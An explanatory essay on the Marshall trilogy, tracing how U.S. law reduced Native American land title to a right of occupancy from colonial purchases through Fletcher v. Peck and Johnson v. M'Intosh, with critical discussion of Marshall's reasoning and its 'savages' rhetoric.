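# The Marshall trilogy and the reduction of Native American title to a right of occupancy

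## Land titles and Indian land sales up to 1810

The Marshall trilogy is lawyers' name for three United States Supreme Court decisions on the land and political status of Native nations, made while John Marshall was chief justice (1801–1835). In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Court refused to recognize titles that private buyers had acquired directly from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), it dismissed a Cherokee suit against Georgia because it held that the Cherokee Nation was not a foreign state. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), it held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. American courts still start from these cases when they decide who owns or governs Native land. The judges and legislators used the word "Indian", which survives in legal terms such as "Indian title".

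The decisions depend on a distinction between rightful possession and full ownership. In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, Marshall accepted that the nations in that case had been "in rightful possession of the land they sold". Yet their buyers got nothing, because in his view the sellers had no full ownership to pass on. That ownership, which this branch of law calls ultimate title or the fee, lay with the government. Native nations had a right of occupancy, which let them live on their land and use it until the government ended the right, by purchase or otherwise. Lawyers call this extinguishment. Ordinary English property law explains part of the distinction, and the rest has to do with what American states had been selling since the Revolution.

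### Owning a farm and living on it

Suppose Ames owns a farm and leases it to Brown for twenty years. Brown now has possession, so he can farm the land and keep everyone else out, including Ames, until the lease ends. Ames has the title, the right of ownership that a court will recognize and enforce. The fullest title in English law is the fee simple, or "the fee", which has no end date and passes to the owner's heirs or to whoever buys it. An owner with that title was "seised in fee". During the lease, Ames's interest is a reversion, the right to have the farm back when the lease ends.

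Ames can sell the farm before Brown's lease ends. Lawyers call any such transfer alienation. If Clark buys the farm in the fifth year, he gets the fee, subject to Brown's lease, and can move in fifteen years later. If he tries to remove Brown sooner by bringing an ejectment, the lawsuit in which the person with the better title recovers possession, he will lose, because Brown has the better right to be there until the lease ends. So one person can hold the fee of land that another rightfully occupies, and can sell it without the occupant's consent, as landlords often do.

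In a different case, Brown owns the farm outright, and Ames has only Brown's binding promise that if he ever sells, he will sell to Ames. This is a pre-emption right. The two cases look the same from outside because Brown lives on the farm in both, but here Ames has no fee and no reversion. Brown can stay for life, leave the farm to his children and never sell. If Clark pays Ames for his interest, Clark gets only the chance to buy the farm if Brown decides to sell.

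Much of the argument up to 1810 was about which of these two farms Indian land resembled, though neither is a good match. Unlike Brown, who got his lease from Ames, Native nations held their land before any king or state claimed it, paid no rent, and had agreed to no date for leaving.

### Colonial purchases and the Proclamation of 1763

English colonists usually paid for the land they settled. The law professor Stuart Banner (2005), in *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, argues that they did so because they thought Native nations owned it. Banner was disputing what he called a near-consensus that the English had not recognized Native ownership. By the late seventeenth century, on his account, English officials had concluded that Native nations owned North America and that anyone who wanted their land would have to buy it, in principle if not always in practice. Some colonists described Native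 people as owners explicitly. Increase Mather and William Penn wrote of "Native Proprietors" or owners, according to a summary of the book, and an early governor of New Haven called the Indians "the true proprietours of the land (for we found it not a vacuum)".

Colonists had practical as well as principled reasons to pay for land. The first settlers were too weak to take it, and later, while France and England competed for Native allies, seizing it would have been politically unwise. Central Michigan University's *A Brief History of Land Transfers* explains that buying was also simpler and cheaper than the war that seizure nearly always brought. Native sellers wanted alliances and manufactured goods, and after epidemics had killed much of the population, many nations held more land than they could use. They also learned how the land market worked, and in the 1760s one colonial land dealer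 complained that it had become very difficult to get land from them without paying too much.

It is less clear what the Indian sellers thought they were selling. Most nations seem to have allocated plots to families and left unclaimed land free to take, and they did not buy and sell land among themselves. Banner writes that individuals owned rights to use land rather than the land itself. The historian Eric Foner, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, objected that Banner calls this use-right property but never works out the consequences of the difference between Native and English ideas of property. That difference matters for the private deeds because a buyer could believe that he had bought the fee while the seller believed that he had agreed to share the use of some woods.

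Colonial governments also bought Indian land. A jury in *Fletcher v. Peck*, later decided by the U.S. Supreme Court, found that James Oglethorpe, who led the first English settlers to Georgia in the 1730s, had purchased "native rights" to part of the country by treaty. He came with a royal charter that purported to grant all the soil from the Savannah River to the Pacific, but the charter only settled which Englishmen could have the land, and they still had to buy the native rights.

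In October 1763, after Britain had defeated France in North America, King George III issued the *Royal Proclamation*, which closed the country west of the Atlantic watershed to settlement and forbade his subjects to buy land there without a royal licence. Inside the settled colonies, private persons could no longer buy land reserved to Indians. A nation that wished to sell had to sell to the Crown (or, in a few colonies, to the proprietor), through the governor, at a public meeting called for the purpose. The King cited the "great Frauds and Abuses" of earlier buyers as his reason. The rule protected Native sellers from some of these abuses but left them with only one lawful buyer, which usually lowers the price.

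The text is ambiguous about ownership. The King described the western country as part of "Our Dominions and Territories", which he was reserving to the Indians as hunting grounds. He also described it as land that nobody had yet ceded or sold to him, which would be odd if he already owned it. Banner argues that many scholars have confused sovereignty, the right to rule a region, with property, the title to its soil. The Crown claimed sovereignty by discovery or charter but still had to buy the soil. That reading explains both phrases, although it assumes that the drafters, who had other concerns, paid close attention to the distinction. Marshall could have decided the 1823 case on the ban on private purchases alone, but he chose broader grounds.

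Settlers and speculators ignored the Proclamation. George Washington, one of the speculators, still paid Native sellers for western land, through agents whom he told to keep the purchases secret because they were illegal.

### The claim of conquest, 1784–1790

Independence ended the authority of the government in London, which had at least tried to hold settlers back. The new governments answered to voters who wanted Native land and to speculators with claims on it. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, many Americans thought that the Native nations that had fought them owed reparations. The country had also promised land to soldiers it could not pay, and it had no other asset to cover its war debts.

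For a few years Congress instead held that the nations allied with Britain had lost their land by losing the war. In October 1784 three American commissioners met the Six Nations, or Iroquois, at Fort Stanwix in New York. In the *Treaty with the Six Nations* the United States "give peace" to the Senecas, Mohawks, Onondagas and Cayugas, take six hostages until those nations return their prisoners, and receive all their claims to the country west of a line running from near Niagara to the Ohio River. The commissioners named no purchase price but promised some goods, which they attributed to the "humane and liberal views" of the United States.

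At Fort McIntosh in Pennsylvania the next January, Native speakers reminded the commissioners that the Ohio was to be a permanent boundary. According to Beaver Heritage's *Treaty of Fort McIntosh*, the commissioners replied, "we claim this country by right of conquest". In the *Treaty With The Wyandot, Etc., 1785*, the United States "allot" the Wyandots and Delawares the land left to them. The *Treaty with the Shawnee, 1786* uses the same word for the lands the Shawnees receive "to live and hunt upon". The Shawnees also give up "all title, or pretence of title" to everything outside the lines. "Allot" implies that the United States already owned the land and was granting part of it back.

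The theory did not last, mainly because the nations concerned rejected it and the United States could not afford to enforce it. Henry Knox, the Secretary of War, estimated the cost in a June 1789 report on the fighting along the Wabash River. He counted 1,500 to 2,000 warriors there and thought an expedition against them would need at least 2,500 men. The whole frontier had fewer than 600 regular troops. Raising and supplying another 1,900 for six months would cost $200,000, far beyond the government's means.

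Knox wrote that the Indians, "being the prior occupants, possess the right of the soil", and that nobody could take it from them without their free consent or a conquest in a just war. He therefore disagreed with the theory, which he reported Congress had believed, that the 1783 peace with Britain gave it "the fee of all the Indian lands" within the national boundaries. A confederation of Native nations had answered from the Huron village in December 1786 that they were the only rightful owners. In July 1788 Congress voted money to buy out claims to land that earlier treaties had supposedly already transferred, and its agents completed the purchase at Fort Harmar in January 1789. Knox took this as conceding the Indians' right to the land.

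Knox treated occupancy as the reason a nation owned its soil, whereas the Marshall Court's opinions later treated it as a right that a nation held instead of ownership. Knox did not propose that Native nations keep their land permanently. He expected white settlement to drive off the game, after which the nations would sell more land "for small considerations", and he expected their numbers to shrink. He argued for buying their land because it was both just and cheap.

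Congress wrote the return to purchase into law in July 1790. Section 4 of the U.S. Congress' *An Act to regulate trade and intercourse with the Indian tribes*, usually called the Trade and Intercourse Act, made every sale of land by Indians invalid unless it took place at a public treaty under federal authority. The section covered sales to private persons and to states, "whether having the right of pre-emption to such lands or not". As Teaching American History's *Royal Proclamation of 1763* points out, this gave the federal government the role the Crown had held. The act lasted only about two years, but Congress repeatedly replaced it with similar acts, and most modern lawsuits over lost Native land are based on its rule. The act regulated who could buy Indian land without defining who owned it, though its reference to the "sale of lands made by any Indians" suggests that Indians had land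 to sell.

### From owners to occupants

By 1790 the federal government had dropped its claim to the fee and resumed buying land from Native nations. But within twenty years American lawyers were describing those nations as occupants of land that belonged to somebody else. Banner argues in his chapter "From ownership to occupancy" that this happened because the states had been selling land that Native nations still held, and lawyers changed their idea of Indian title to fit the sales.

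The states were short of money and had soldiers to reward, so they issued grants without waiting for a treaty. At first lawyers could respectably describe a grant as the state's promise to hand over land that the Native nation still owned, if the state ever acquired it. The buyer had what property law calls an executory interest, a right that may become possession later. In 1791 Virginia's highest court heard an early case in which Thomas Marshall, the future chief justice's father, challenged a grant to the war hero George Rogers Clark on the ground that nobody had yet extinguished the Indian title. The court upheld the grant but held that Clark bore the risk of the Indian claim and would have to yield to it if it proved good. Courts in Pennsylvania and Tennessee soon ruled the same way, and the trade in such grants grew.

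Buyers resold the land to other buyers, using deeds with the usual language of land and fee. If the holder of such a deed owned the fee, the people living on the land had to have something less. The first American court to hold this explicitly in a reported decision was North Carolina's, in *Strother v. Cathey* (1807). It held that the state had the fee and the tribe had a right of occupancy, which the federal government could end without gaining the fee. In New York, the judges called the nature of Indian title an open question in 1808, but a year later they held that a deed from Indian sellers was not a source of title, because every title had to come from the Crown.

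Some buyers and sellers still distinguished between owning land and holding the right to buy it from the Indians. Massachusetts had a claim to Seneca land in western New York, and it sold the financier Robert Morris what it correctly called the pre-emption right. Morris meant to sell on to the Holland Land Company. The company evidently considered a right to buy worth much less than the land itself, and it refused to pay until Morris had removed the Senecas' right of occupancy. He sent his son Thomas to negotiate at Big Tree in 1797. The historian Michael Leroy Oberg describes an ugly council of bribes and alcohol, at which Morris acquired all the land except twelve reservations.

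Federal officials resisted the states' view. In a private letter of April 1790 in the Papers of the War Department, Knox wrote that Georgia had no right to extinguish Indian claims and so could not pass that right to the companies to which it had sold Chickasaw and Choctaw country. Jefferson, then Secretary of State, took the same position in August 1791 in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Henry Knox*. Until the Indians ceded their land by treaty, he wrote, "no act of a State can give a right to such lands", and the government would remove settlers by force if it had to. He also called the Indians' interest a right to the "occupation" of their lands, but he used the word to argue that the states had nothing to sell, not to limit Indian title as the later doctrine did.

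In 1791 lawyers described such land as belonging to the Indian nation, with the state's grantee hoping to get it. By 1826 a Tennessee judge was treating the land as the grantee's and the Indian title as a burden on it. North Carolina had granted the land to a man named Stuart in 1800, well before the Cherokee treaty of 1819 that covered it. In *Cornet v. Winton's Lessee*, Judge Catron called the grant valid between the state and Stuart but "incumbered with the Indian title", as property can be encumbered by a mortgage.

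Banner's account fits these cases well, though its dating is more open to argument. Congress had plainly claimed the fee in the treaties of 1784–86, before any of the state decisions, so the idea that Native nations lived on the government's land predates the 1790s. The state decisions gave that idea a new basis. The commissioners had relied on victory in war, and had to give way when the United States could not win on the Wabash. State judges did not need a military victory, because they were settling disputes between white claimants and no Native nation was in court to contradict them.

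Foner dated the decline in respect for Native property to about the same time as Banner, beginning after independence and deepening in the nineteenth century. His main complaint was that Banner underplayed violence. Banner writes that Americans obtained much more land by purchase than by conquest, but gives no figures. Foner's counterexample is the treaty that transferred most of Ohio and Indiana for a fee after Anthony Wayne destroyed the Native forces at Fallen Timbers in 1794, and it is unclear whether that should count as a purchase. Foner also thought Banner exaggerated his own originality, since other historians had already written about Native sellers as shrewd negotiators and about English recognition of their rights. Both points seem fair. Neither damages Banner's argument about lawyers, but they limit what it can explain, since a change in legal theory does little to explain why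 a defeated nation signed.

### *Fletcher v. Peck*

The question reached the Supreme Court through a scandal over a land sale by Georgia. In January 1795 the state legislature sold four companies a large part of what is now Alabama and Mississippi, usually estimated at about 35 million acres, for $500,000, or less than a cent and a half an acre. People called it the Yazoo sale, after a river in the region. The Georgia Company owed the most, $50,000 down and another $200,000 by November. The promoters had promised shares in the land to legislators who voted for the bill. Furious voters elected a new legislature, which in February 1796 declared the sale void and ordered the clerks to strike it from the public records.

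The repealing act is inconsistent about who owned the land. The legislators declared the territory "the sole property of the state", subject only to the federal treaty power that would enable Georgia to buy the Indian title "under its pre-emption right". Georgia was thus claiming both to own the land already and to have the first right to buy it.

By then much of the land had gone to investors in the North. One tract of 500,000 acres, a strip about four and a half miles deep running from the Mississippi to the Tombigbee River, had passed from the Georgia Company's founders to James Greenleaf, then to Nathaniel Prime, and then, two weeks after the repeal, to Oliver Phelps. John Peck and a partner bought four-fifths of it in 1800. In 1803 Peck sold Robert Fletcher 15,000 acres for $3,000, or twenty cents an acre. Fletcher's share was undivided, so he had no specific parcel that he could locate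 on a map or move to, and Native nations were living on the land.

Peck's deed contained covenants, which are promises about the title that a seller must pay for if they prove false. He promised that Georgia in 1795 had been "legally seised in fee" of the land, except that the Indian title to part of it still had to be extinguished. He also promised that the legislature had good right to sell, and that no later legislature had lawfully impaired the title. Fletcher sued him for breaking every promise. The promises match the open legal questions about Yazoo land so closely that the two men were very probably cooperating to get a ruling. Justice William Johnson wrote that the case looked "feigned".

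Marshall's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fletcher v. Peck*, delivered in March 1810, is famous for holding that Georgia could not use the repeal to take the land back from later purchasers who had bought without knowing of the bribery. A grant is a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. The Court also declined to look into the legislators' motives in a suit between two private citizens.

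The remaining issue, under the first covenant, was whether Georgia had been seised in fee of land where Native nations lived. The trial jury had recited more than a century of charters, treaties and proclamations, declared itself "ignorant" of the answer, and left the question to the court. Fletcher's lawyer argued that the Proclamation of 1763 had removed the western lands from Georgia. He also argued that the Crown had only ever held a right of pre-emption over Indian land, and that this right had passed to the United States, leaving Georgia with a possibility too remote to sell.

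When a justice, almost certainly Johnson, asked whether Georgia could convey its interest, Peck's side gave the fullest answer. Counsel argued that Indian title was "a mere occupancy for the purpose of hunting", that Indians ranged over the land without truly inhabiting it, and that their right was "not to be transferred, but extinguished". They cited Vattel, Montesquieu and Adam Smith, three Europeans who had never crossed the Atlantic and who wrongly believed that Native Americans did not farm. They also revived the claim of conquest, arguing that the conquerors had let the conquered tribes occupy part of the land until the conquerors wanted it.

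Marshall expressly adopted none of this. He dealt first with the Proclamation, calling its reservation of western land a temporary arrangement that had suspended settlement without moving Georgia's boundary. At the end of the opinion, he mentioned that the judges had doubted whether a state could be seised in fee of land subject to Indian title, and were concerned that ruling it could might let the state's buyers bring ejectment against the Native inhabitants. He addressed both points in a single sentence, saying the majority thought that Indian title was "certainly to be respected by all courts, until it be legitimately extinguished", but that its nature was not "absolutely repugnant to seisin in fee on the part of the state".

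Marshall gave no reasons. The first half of the sentence seems meant to keep Yazoo investors from evicting anyone, and the second half to keep their deeds valid. This is the arrangement on Ames's first farm, where Clark owns the fee and Brown stays on the land. But someone who buys leased land can read the lease to see when it ends, whereas Marshall did not say what Indian title was, how anyone could legitimately extinguish it, or whether that power belonged to Georgia or to the United States.

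Johnson, who dissented more often than most of Marshall's colleagues, agreed that Georgia could not revoke its own grant, though he based this on "the reason and nature of things" and not on the contract clause. He disagreed with the majority about the Indian title, objecting that the Court was giving Georgia a fee subject to another estate, "we know not what", which might turn out to leave the state with nothing.

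Johnson's own analysis began with the particular nations. Some had dissolved themselves and come under state law, and others had agreed by treaty that they existed at a state's will. The nations west of Georgia had done neither. The United States made treaties with them as an independent people, bought land from them and kept intruders out, and he thought this practice established that they owned the soil. The law allows a fee to wait behind a lease but not behind another fee, so Georgia could not hold the fee if the nations did.

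In Justice Johnson's view, Georgia had the right to acquire the land by purchase or conquest, to the exclusion of everyone else. This limited the Indian nations' title only by "an exclusion of all competitors from their markets". He argued that a power to buy a fee simple "when the proprietors should be pleased to sell" could not itself be called a fee simple. Georgia had also given up its powers of conquest and pre-emption to the United States under the Constitution, he reasoned, so it had to wait for the federal government to act, and its deed could operate only as a promise to convey the land later.

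Johnson was probably right about the law as it stood in 1810. His view explained why governments kept paying for land, which Marshall's sentence for the majority did not, and it matched what most lawyers had thought twenty years earlier. It would also have made Peck liable on his first covenant and cast doubt on every similar grant in circulation, a problem that Marshall's sentence avoided for the holders of those grants.

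Judges soon treated the sentence in *Fletcher v. Peck* as stronger authority than it was. During the argument of another land case in 1815, Marshall asked a lawyer whether a state could grant land before the Indian title was extinguished. Joseph Story, who had argued for Peck in 1810 and had since joined the Court, interrupted the lawyer's answer to say that *Fletcher* had decided the question. Two years later, sitting as a trial judge in Massachusetts, Story cited the case as authority that the states owned Indian land in fee. Justice Bushrod Washington told a Pennsylvania jury the same. Marshall relied on the case in 1823, and Johnson, who was still on the Court, did not dissent again.

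## Johnson v. M'Intosh, 1823

Marshall had held in *Fletcher v. Peck* that a state could own land subject to Indian title, but he had not explained what Indian title was. He returned to the question in February 1823, in a dispute over land in southern Illinois. Joshua Johnson and Thomas Graham claimed the land under a deed from the Piankeshaw nation. William McIntosh, whose name the Court spelled M'Intosh, claimed it under a patent, the document by which the United States grants public land to its first private owner. The Court ruled for McIntosh, and Marshall justified the decision with a general theory of who owned the continent's land, although no Native nation was a party to the case.

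### The purchases of 1773 and 1775

Instead of going to trial, the lawyers for the two sides wrote a joint statement of facts and asked the judge to apply the law to it, a procedure described in the notes to USC's *Johnson v MIntosh* (2020). The twenty-four agreed facts fill the first twenty pages of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh*.

According to the facts agreed by the lawyers, chiefs of the Illinois nation, a union of the Kaskaskias, Peorias and Cahokias, sold two tracts to a trader named William Murray and his partners at the British post of Kaskaskia in July 1773, for goods worth $24,000. One tract was the southern tip of what is now Illinois, between the Mississippi and the Ohio, and the other ran up the Illinois River. In October 1775, at Vincennes on the Wabash, a chief named Tabac and other Piankeshaw chiefs sold two more tracts for $31,000. The twenty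 buyers included Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, and Thomas Johnson of Maryland. Before each sale, the parties held public talks for a month, with interpreters. Both nations understood their deeds and shared out the goods, and they had owned the land absolutely until they sold it.

The Doctrine of Discovery project doubts this account, arguing in *The Marshall Trilogy* that the land companies chose the wording of the deeds and then attributed their own commercial intentions to the sellers. The companies probably did choose the wording, which is English legal language for property transfers throughout. But the French had allowed private purchases from Native nations in Illinois for decades, so selling land to a trader was not a new idea at Kaskaskia.

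Because the buyers were unsure of the law, both deeds conveyed the land either to them or to King George III for their benefit, whichever the law would allow. The Proclamation of 1763 had forbidden such purchases, and in January 1774 the British commander at Kaskaskia, on orders from the Crown, publicly declared the first purchase invalid. The chiefs reportedly stood by the sale, according to History on Trial's *Supreme Court*. The Revolution then kept the buyers from taking possession.

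The two groups of investors merged their claims and petitioned Congress from 1781 to 1816 to confirm them. Their well-placed shareholders included James Wilson, later a Supreme Court justice, and Robert Morris, the financier who also dealt in Seneca land. In 1810 they offered to accept federal debt certificates instead of the land. A House committee turned them down the next January, citing the long series of colonial laws against private purchases.

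Meanwhile the United States bought the same land. The Kaskaskias ceded theirs by treaty in 1803. The Piankeshaws deeded theirs a second time, thirty years after the first, as the law professor Blake Watson recounts in *Buying America from the Indians*. McIntosh, a Scot who had served in the British army, bought his Illinois land from the federal government at two dollars an acre and received a patent for 11,560 acres in July 1818. The agreed facts in the case include Virginia's cession of the region to Congress in 1784 and this patent, but omit the treaties between them in which the Native nations sold to the United States.

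Thomas Johnson died in 1819 and left his share of the 1775 purchase to his son and grandson, who sued McIntosh in ejectment. If the Piankeshaws had owned the land in 1775 and could sell it to anyone, they no longer had it to cede to the United States thirty years later, and the United States could not have sold McIntosh valid title.

### How the companies arranged the suit

Johnson's heirs and McIntosh had no dispute with each other. In *Conquest by Law* (2005), the legal historian Lindsay Robertson used the land companies' records to show that the companies' lawyer had arranged the case. Sheila Simon's *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (2023) retells the story from Robertson's book and Watson's.

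Some of the case's fictions were routine. Ejectment was formally a tenant's action, so a claimant would invent a tenant who had leased the land from him and an intruder who had thrown the tenant out. Here the two were named Thomas Troublesome and Simon Peaceable, and the "lessee" in the case's full title is the invented tenant.

Robert Goodloe Harper, who argued before the Supreme Court more often than any other lawyer of his day, arranged the lawsuit. He chose Thomas Johnson as plaintiff because Johnson, a former governor and briefly a Supreme Court justice, was the companies' most respectable shareholder. When Johnson died, Harper substituted his heirs. Harper first meant to sue in Indiana, where the only federal judge had once worked for the companies, and sent another shareholder, Benjamin Gratz, to find a defendant. Gratz found one, but the judge had qualms about his conflict of interest,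 so Harper moved the case to Illinois and Gratz recruited McIntosh. McIntosh may have wanted to embarrass William Henry Harrison, who had once won a slander suit against him. Harrison had negotiated the federal purchases, and the case could have produced a ruling that his treaties had bought nothing.

Harper took the agreed facts from a petition to Congress that he had drafted himself in 1810. The court swore in a jury and then dismissed it. The judge ruled for McIntosh without giving reasons. Harper had planned this because he wanted a judgment he could appeal. McIntosh cooperated by waiving the bond that the plaintiffs should have posted.

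In *Fletcher*, Harper had been one of the lawyers for Peck who called Indian title a mere occupancy for hunting. In *Johnson*, he and Daniel Webster argued that Native nations owned their soil and could sell it. McIntosh's lawyers took a position close to Harper's old one. *The Doctrine of Discovery and the Elusive Definition of Indian Title* (Watson, 2011) quotes their contention that Indians had no property in the tracts "which they wandered over". The lawyers relied on John Locke's theory that people make land their own by working it, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*.

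The two sides may not have claimed the same land. Eric Kades (2001), in *History and Interpretation of the Great Case of Johnson v. M'Intosh*, was apparently the first scholar to check. He took McIntosh's purchases from the district court file and the Illinois land records, mapped them against the companies' four tracts, and concluded that they did not overlap, in which case McIntosh's title was never at risk.

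Simon disagrees. She teaches at a law school that stands on land McIntosh bought, and she retraced the northern boundary in the 1773 deed landmark by landmark, from Mary's River on the Mississippi through the "Crab Tree Plains" to the Ohio near Old Shawneetown. She could not find one landmark, the "Big Buffalo Hoofs". Her boundary runs farther north than the one on Kades's map and takes in much of McIntosh's land. She puts the overlap at 1,760 acres, but she counts each quarter section as 40 acres instead of 160, so the overlap on her own map should be a good deal larger. It is with a tract that the Illinois sold in 1773, whereas the lawyers had told the Court that McIntosh's land lay in a tract the Piankeshaws sold in 1775, under the only deed that named Thomas Johnson. If she is right, the parties did have conflicting claims, but they described the wrong ones to the Court.

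Neither side had much reason to care. The agreed facts valued the dispute at $2,000 or more, though Winnifred Sullivan's *A History of America* puts the land at stake at 43,000 square miles. Harper hoped his stipulations had settled every question except the effect of the 1763 Proclamation, but Marshall reopened the others.

### The argument from discovery

Counsel argued the case over four days, and Marshall delivered the opinion nine days later, on February 28. He accepted that the chiefs had their people's authority to sell and that the nations rightfully possessed the land (p. 572). The remaining question was whether Indians could give, and private persons receive, a title that American courts would enforce. He wrote that title to land depends entirely on the law of the nation where the land lies, so he would look beyond "abstract justice" to the principles his own government had adopted.

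This let Marshall disregard the parties' agreement that the sellers were absolute owners. Such an agreement can bind a court on what happened but not on the law, and ownership is largely a legal conclusion. But Marshall was assuming that in 1775 the Wabash country lay within a nation whose land law was English, even though the lawyers had agreed that the Piankeshaws were free and independent and held their country in full sovereignty.

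Marshall then stated the discovery rule (p. 573). The nations of Europe all wanted American land, and to avoid fighting each other for it, they agreed that discovery gave title to the discoverer's government "against all other European governments". The discoverer could complete this title by taking possession. Because the title excluded other Europeans, only the discoverer could acquire the soil from the inhabitants. The discoverer and the inhabitants would regulate relations between themselves.

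Up to this point Marshall had described a pre-emption right, but on the next page he went further. He wrote that the inhabitants' rights were never entirely disregarded but were "to a considerable extent impaired" (p. 574). The inhabitants remained "the rightful occupants of the soil", with a legal claim to keep possession and use the land as they chose. They could no longer sell it to whomever they pleased, however, because discovery "gave exclusive title to those who made it". Here Marshall omitted his earlier qualification that the title held "against all other European governments".

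The theory depends on that omission. Suppose Ames and Clark agree that only Ames may bid for Brown's farm. Brown, who signed nothing, still owns his farm, although he will probably get less for it. A rule among European governments could likewise stop a Frenchman from buying land in Virginia, but it is harder to see how it could transfer ownership from people who had not agreed to it and mostly did not know of it. Robertson, quoted by Watson, observed that pre-emption had historically meant only an exclusive right to buy, and that Marshall's wording was "a significant, if subtle, expansion".

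Marshall supported the larger claim with what governments had done. They had asserted "ultimate dominion" and granted the soil while Native nations still lived on it, and everyone understood that the grantees took title subject to the Indian right of occupancy (p. 574). He traced this practice over ten pages, from John Cabot's commission in 1496 to the peace of 1763. By Kades's count, he mentioned at least nine times that the Crown had made its grants while Indians occupied the land. He argued that the charters could not be void, and that they granted more than governing power because they expressly conveyed land, soil and waters (p. 580). Almost every title in the older colonies depended on them (p. 579).

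Legal History Blog (2010) reports that Banner, Robertson and the legal scholar Brian Slattery all found Marshall's account badly inadequate, and that he took much of it from his own biography of George Washington. He was right that the charters used the language of ownership, but he said almost nothing about the payments that settlers usually then made to the people living there. The third agreed fact in the case was that English settlers everywhere had first obtained the "right of soil" by purchase or conquest, or else had the Native nation's consent. That would explain why nobody had objected to the charters, a silence that Marshall took as proof that they conveyed the land. His rule was also less universal than he claimed, since the French had recognized private purchases in Illinois itself.

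The companies had given Marshall some contrary evidence, including an opinion by two British law officers, Pratt and Yorke, that buyers needed no royal patent for land acquired from "Indian princes or governments". Murray had relied on it when he argued with the commander at Kaskaskia. Marshall replied that the officers had been writing about India (pp. 599–600), and he was right. Rhode Island was harder to explain. Its settlers had bought their land from Native nations without a charter, and Charles II's later charter recited that they held it "by purchase and consent of the said natives". Marshall answered that the settlers had still thought it necessary to ask the King for a charter, and that it would have been "as unwise as ungracious" to evict them (p. 603). This is a fair explanation, but the King had willingly recited a Native sale as the source of his subjects' possession, which is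 at least awkward for a theory of exclusive title.

After independence, Marshall continued, the United States inherited what Britain had held. The states had "a clear title" to all the land within the 1783 boundaries, "subject only to the Indian right of occupancy", and only the government with constitutional authority to extinguish that right could do so (p. 585). It could extinguish the right by purchase or conquest (p. 587). He then argued that two persons or governments cannot hold "an absolute title" to the same land at once. American institutions recognized the absolute title of the Crown, so Native nations could not have one (p. 588).

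Justice Johnson had started from the same premise in *Fletcher* and concluded that Georgia lacked the fee. The premise shows only that one party must lack it. To show that the Native nations lacked it, Marshall needed historical evidence, and where that evidence was weak, he relied on conquest.

### Conquest and the "fierce savages"

Marshall declined to discuss whether farmers and merchants had a right "on abstract principles" to expel hunters, because "conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny", whatever individuals might think of the original justice of the claim (p. 588). Britain had asserted title to all Indian land within its colonies and had maintained that claim by force as far as the Mississippi. American courts derived their authority from the government that had inherited this title, so they could not question it (p. 589).

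This is hard to dispute as a statement about courts, since a court that denied the United States' title to its own territory would also be denying the source of its own authority. But the statement did not fit the facts of the case. The parties had agreed that France never conquered the nations of the region, and that after 1763 these nations became Britain's allies and lived under its protection. War had settled the rival claims of Britain and France, and the United States later acquired the disputed land by treaty.

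Marshall himself raised a second difficulty. Under the ordinary law of conquest, the victor usually absorbs the conquered as subjects or citizens, and both humanity and policy require that their rights to property "should remain unimpaired" (p. 589). If the Illinois and Piankeshaws had been conquered, they still owned their land under this rule, so Marshall needed a reason why it did not protect them.

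Marshall wrote that the Court did not mean to defend the principles Europeans had applied to Indian title, but that those principles might find "some excuse, if not justification" in the character of the people concerned. He described the tribes as "fierce savages whose occupation was war", who lived mainly from the forest. In his view, to leave them in possession was "to leave the country a wilderness", and they were too brave and high-spirited to be governed (p. 590). The Europeans therefore had to give up their "pompous claims", enforce them by the sword, or live in constant danger of massacre. In the wars that followed, he wrote, the whites were "not always the aggressors". As the settlers advanced, the game fled and the Indians followed it into the forest (pp. 590–591).

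The description was wrong about how these people lived. Like most nations east of the Mississippi, the Illinois and their neighbours grew corn, beans and squash around settled villages, and also hunted. When Anthony Wayne's army marched through the Ohio country in 1794, he reported that he had never seen such immense fields of corn anywhere in America, and his soldiers destroyed them. Eastern settlers had copied Native crops and often moved onto Native clearings, so a Virginian of Marshall's generation could easily have known that Native people farmed.

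It also contradicts the agreed facts. The lawyers had described nations with known boundaries between their territories and an established procedure for selling land. These nations negotiated for a month at a trading post and had their deeds recorded by a notary. The 1773 deed uses an "ancient Shawanese town" as a landmark. Harper had obvious reasons to make the sellers look orderly, and the facts should be read with that in mind. But no evidence before the Court supported the opposite description of the Illinois or the Piankeshaws, and Marshall cited none.

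Marshall called his description of Native Americans as "savages" an excuse, but the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy (2006), in *Property and Empire*, argues that the theory behind it frames the reasoning of the whole case. Under that theory, European jurists ranked societies by stages of development and allowed "civilized" ones to override the property rules of those they thought primitive. The order of Marshall's argument supports Purdy. After describing Native Americans this way, Marshall concluded that the usual law of conquest was "incapable of application to a people under such circumstances", and that some "new and different rule" was unavoidable (p. 591). Without that description, he would have been left with the usual rule, under which the conquered keep their land.

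Marshall conceded that converting the discovery of an inhabited country into conquest might seem extravagant, but he held that the principle's success made it law. If a nation asserts such a principle and sustains it, acquires a country under it, and "the property of the great mass of the community originates in it", then it becomes the law of the land and "cannot be questioned" (p. 591). He applied the same reasoning to the companion principle that Indians were only occupants, to be protected in possession while at peace but unable to transfer absolute title. This restriction might be "opposed to natural right", he wrote, but courts could not reject it if the country's system of settlement depended on it (pp. 591–592).

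Marshall did not claim that the rule was just, and he came close to saying that it was not. He argued that by 1823 too many people owned farms under it for a court to undo it. Property law does often protect settled expectations, including those that began in wrongdoing, as he had held for the Yazoo buyers. But most settlers east of the Appalachians would have kept good title even if the companies had won, because a government or proprietor had both bought their land from its Native owners and granted it. The grants most at risk were those that states had made before anyone had bought the land.

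Marshall then returned to *Fletcher* and explained how two titles could exist together. Indian occupancy was no more incompatible with a government's fee "than a lease for years, and might as effectually bar an ejectment" (p. 592). The comparison put Native nations in Brown's place on the leased farm. On paper, this gave them valuable protection, since a person holding a state or federal grant could not sue them off their land. But unlike a landlord, who cannot end a lease early because he wants the farm, Marshall's government could end occupancy by purchase or conquest. He did not say which wars would count as conquest.

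### The buyer under Piankeshaw law

After discussing the lease, Marshall took "another view" of the question (p. 593), one that did not depend on discovery. He reasoned that even if a Native nation could change its customs and let an individual hold part of its land separately, the land would still be part of its territory, and the buyer would hold it under that nation's law and protection. As far as the property is concerned, a purchaser "incorporates himself with them". If the nation later cancelled his grant, Marshall knew of no tribunal that could set the cancellation aside.

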